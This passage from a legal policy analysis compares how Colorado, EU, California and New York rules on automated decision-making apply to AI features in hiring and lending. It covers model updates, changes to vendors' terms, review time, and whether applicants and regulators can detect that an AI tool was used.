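| Colorado chatbot law | Changes if the product becomes mainly conversational | No change | No change | Can change, because some exclusions depend on marketing |
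| Risk to the person | Changes only if the new output reaches a decision | Changes | Usually changes | Rarely changes |

**A new model in an old feature.** An update can change a feature's legal label without changing its risk, as when a spreadsheet gains an assistant that its user ignores. It can also change the risk while barely affecting how the law treats the feature. Suppose an update makes an email program sort messages by predicted interest instead of date, which puts 15 people at a real disadvantage. The EU's Article 22 and California's rules don't depend on the technique, so the update changes the result under them only if someone can show that a decision took place. Under the EU AI Act, the result depends on the vendor's purpose, which is still sorting mail.

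Colorado's act requires a developer to tell each deployer about a "material update", meaning one likely to affect the software's output in a way relevant to its intended use. The developer can use public release notes if it tells deployers directly that they exist. The duty applies only to software marketed or otherwise supplied for consequential decisions. The recruitment vendor therefore has to announce that it has changed the model behind its ranking button, but the email vendor can change how it orders inboxes without telling Colorado employers.

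On Monday the letting agent uses the spreadsheet function to label repair requests by urgency, and on Tuesday he changes a few words in the formula and uses it to label applicants. A mistake can now keep a family from getting the flat, rather than leave a tap dripping for another week. Decision-based triggers take this change of purpose into account, which is the best argument for them.

One question from a user has much less effect under the EU AI Act, because it probably doesn't change the system's intended purpose. This gives the vendor certainty, but it protects the applicant only from uses that someone planned.

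A tool's purpose can also change without anyone noticing. Colorado's exclusion for tools that an individual uses "solely" to summarise probably covers the manager with the six interview summaries. If she then asks the meeting assistant who gave the best answers, the exclusion no longer applies, and her firm won't know that it now owes five of the candidates an explanation.

Suppose a regional director who attended none of the interviews makes the choice instead of the manager, and reads the six half-page summaries in ten minutes. Whatever the assistant left out or reworded then has far more effect on who gets the job.

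Colorado's trigger is wider than California's, since it is supposed to catch software that merely assists a decision, but it may protect these applicants less. California counts a person as involved only if he reviews the other relevant information as well as the output, and the director has looked only at the output. On a literal reading, the firm has therefore used ADMT, although it could reply that a summary can't replace anyone's judgment. In Colorado, the exclusion still applies because the assistant is still only summarising.

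Colorado's adopted rules treat rankings and scores sensibly. In an example from Staney's recruiting newsletter, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The state presumes that the score influenced her, but she can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

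The rules also count evidence that the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for the review, a factor the August standards did not mention. A reviewer's time is easier to check than her state of mind. At five minutes each, reading all 80 applications in the ranking case would take six hours and forty minutes. The recruiter who read 20 spent an hour and forty minutes, and her calendar may show it. Staney worries that employers bought these tools to save that time, and that most teams have never written down what their review consists of.

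Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in October that presuming influence whenever the reviewer agrees with the software removes the incentive to review carefully. The adopted example weakens this objection, because careful review exempts the manager from the law's duties. The bigger problem is that the record of a review can look excellent even when the outcome is bad, as it would have for the résumé screeners in the University of Washington experiment.

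**New terms of use.** Suppose the chat assistant's vendor had no rule about lending until March 1, when it added a term prohibiting customers from using the assistant for lending. If the loan officer asks the same question on February 28 and March 2, his customers are in the same position on both days.

Colorado's exclusion for chat assistants isn't available on the first day, because no policy prohibits the use. On the second day, the bank can claim the exclusion if a court decides that the officer's own intention doesn't count. The result under EU law could also change if the vendor had until then offered the assistant for all uses. The edit changes nothing under Article 22, California's rules or New York's law, which is the better outcome.

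New terms can have an effect, since some banks will read the sentence, warn their staff and buy a product made for lending. A vendor could also have its assistant decline to advise on individual loan applications. A condition that rewarded this kind of measure would be much easier to defend than one that a vendor can meet by adding a sentence to its terms.

### How common these uses are

The ranking button and the bank's bot are products that someone bought. The other four features come with general software, so their importance depends on how many people have that software and what they do with it.

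Employers increasingly get such features without asking for them. Staney reports that on December 1, 2026, OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for enterprise customers and described them as able to "take on ongoing responsibilities". When an employer has to switch an agent on, there is a record such as a decision, a budget or at least an email to the IT department, but an agent that is on by default may begin sorting or drafting before anyone has asked whether it will affect job applicants.

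Staney also cites a JobAssist survey of nearly 5,000 workers. Among people who use several AI systems, 59% said that delegating to and managing these systems had become a meaningful part of their job. Only 24% said that this work appeared in their job description or performance goals. The survey suggests that a compliance officer who used those documents to list the company's regulated uses of AI would miss most of this work.

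The figures cover only people who already use more than one system, and they don't show how often the work concerned decisions about a person. Work missing from a job description isn't necessarily forbidden, because managers often welcome it without writing it down.

Survey figures on use like the loan officer's would also be hard to trust. He broke the vendor's terms and perhaps his bank's rules, so he has a reason to lie. The manager with the reordered inbox would answer honestly but incorrectly, because she doesn't know that the assistant affected her choice. Surveys will therefore tend to understate unapproved use, and they can't count unnoticed use.

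US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October 2026 while hires slipped to 5.4 million, according to official figures that Staney cites. He expects the same recruiters to have less time for each list of candidates. A recruiter with less time is more likely to ask an assistant which applicants look strongest and less likely to check what it left out.

### Who can see that a feature was involved

Colorado's rules give people who lose a job or a loan useful rights, but nearly all of those rights begin with a notice from the business. According to Staney, once the business has sent its explanation, it must answer a request for more information within 15 days, confirm a request for human review within 10 and complete the review within 45. A firm that doesn't know it used covered software won't send a notice, and the applicant, who usually sees only the result, won't know there is anything to request.

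An explanation can be valuable when people do receive one. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, an employer gives a software score and its interviewers' scores equal weight, and must tell an unsuccessful candidate that it did. New York City's hiring law would usually not cover that employer, because the software score would not outweigh any other criterion.

The October draft went further and treated a final rank, score or recommendation as personal data that the business must hand over on request. Crenshaw objects that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud or credit model operates. This concern is fair for fraud models but much weaker for the ranking button, where telling an applicant that she ranked 61st out of 80 explains why nobody read her application.

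This helps the loan officer's customer only if the bank knows about the chat. She will still get a notice of refusal, because federal credit law requires lenders to give reasons. Colorado lets a lender rely on that notice if it also meets the act's requirements, and suggests adding a brief statement that covered software influenced the decision. Without the statement, she may read that her income is irregular and be unable to tell whether that reason came from the officer or the assistant.

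Regulators can demand records that may not exist. Colorado's act requires deployers to keep records for three years if they are reasonably necessary to show compliance. Its examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation of changes made to reduce risks, but it doesn't mention the questions staff typed or the answers they got.

Sampling files would be an unreliable way for a regulator to find loan decisions that involved a chat assistant. As a rough illustration, if one loan officer in ten consults an assistant on one application in twenty, that is one decision in 200. A regulator who pulled 100 files at random would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of those decisions. The file would contain an application, a refusal and the officer's reasons, like the other 99.

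Conversation logs would be better evidence. If the officer used an assistant that the bank provides, the bank could search the stored conversations for customers' names. If he used a personal account on his phone, only the vendor has the conversation, and it has no reason to look. A bank that bans all chat assistants may push its staff to use personal accounts instead. Approving one assistant and keeping its logs probably protects borrowers better, although employees may reasonably dislike having their questions stored.

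Colorado's enforcement provisions add to the uncertainty. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. From January 2028, the Attorney General will report the number of enforcement actions and correction periods to legislators every year. A low number could mean that businesses comply or that nobody can see what they do. Researchers already met this problem in New York. Staney reports that enforcement is also suspended in xAI's case until two weeks after the judge rules.

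Colorado will know more about chatbots than about software used in decisions about people, because chatbot operators must file annual reports and businesses using decision software don't have to file anything. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the Attorney General can require the reports to include further measures of how well operators' safeguards work.

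The rules' ban on using AI in the human review has the same problem. A rejected applicant can ask for a person to review her case, and under the rules as Staney quotes them, AI "may not assist" in that review. If the reviewer pastes her application into a chat assistant for a second opinion, the applicant is no more likely to find out than she was the first time.

In the six cases, people who can see what the software did aren't necessarily covered by these laws. The customer who believed the bank's bot has the best evidence, because she can save the conversation and compare it with the bank's published rules, but she is the person these laws are least likely to cover. The 15 people whose applications the email software moved down the inbox have no evidence. Only the email vendor could find out which messages the software moved, and it has no reason to know that they were job applications.
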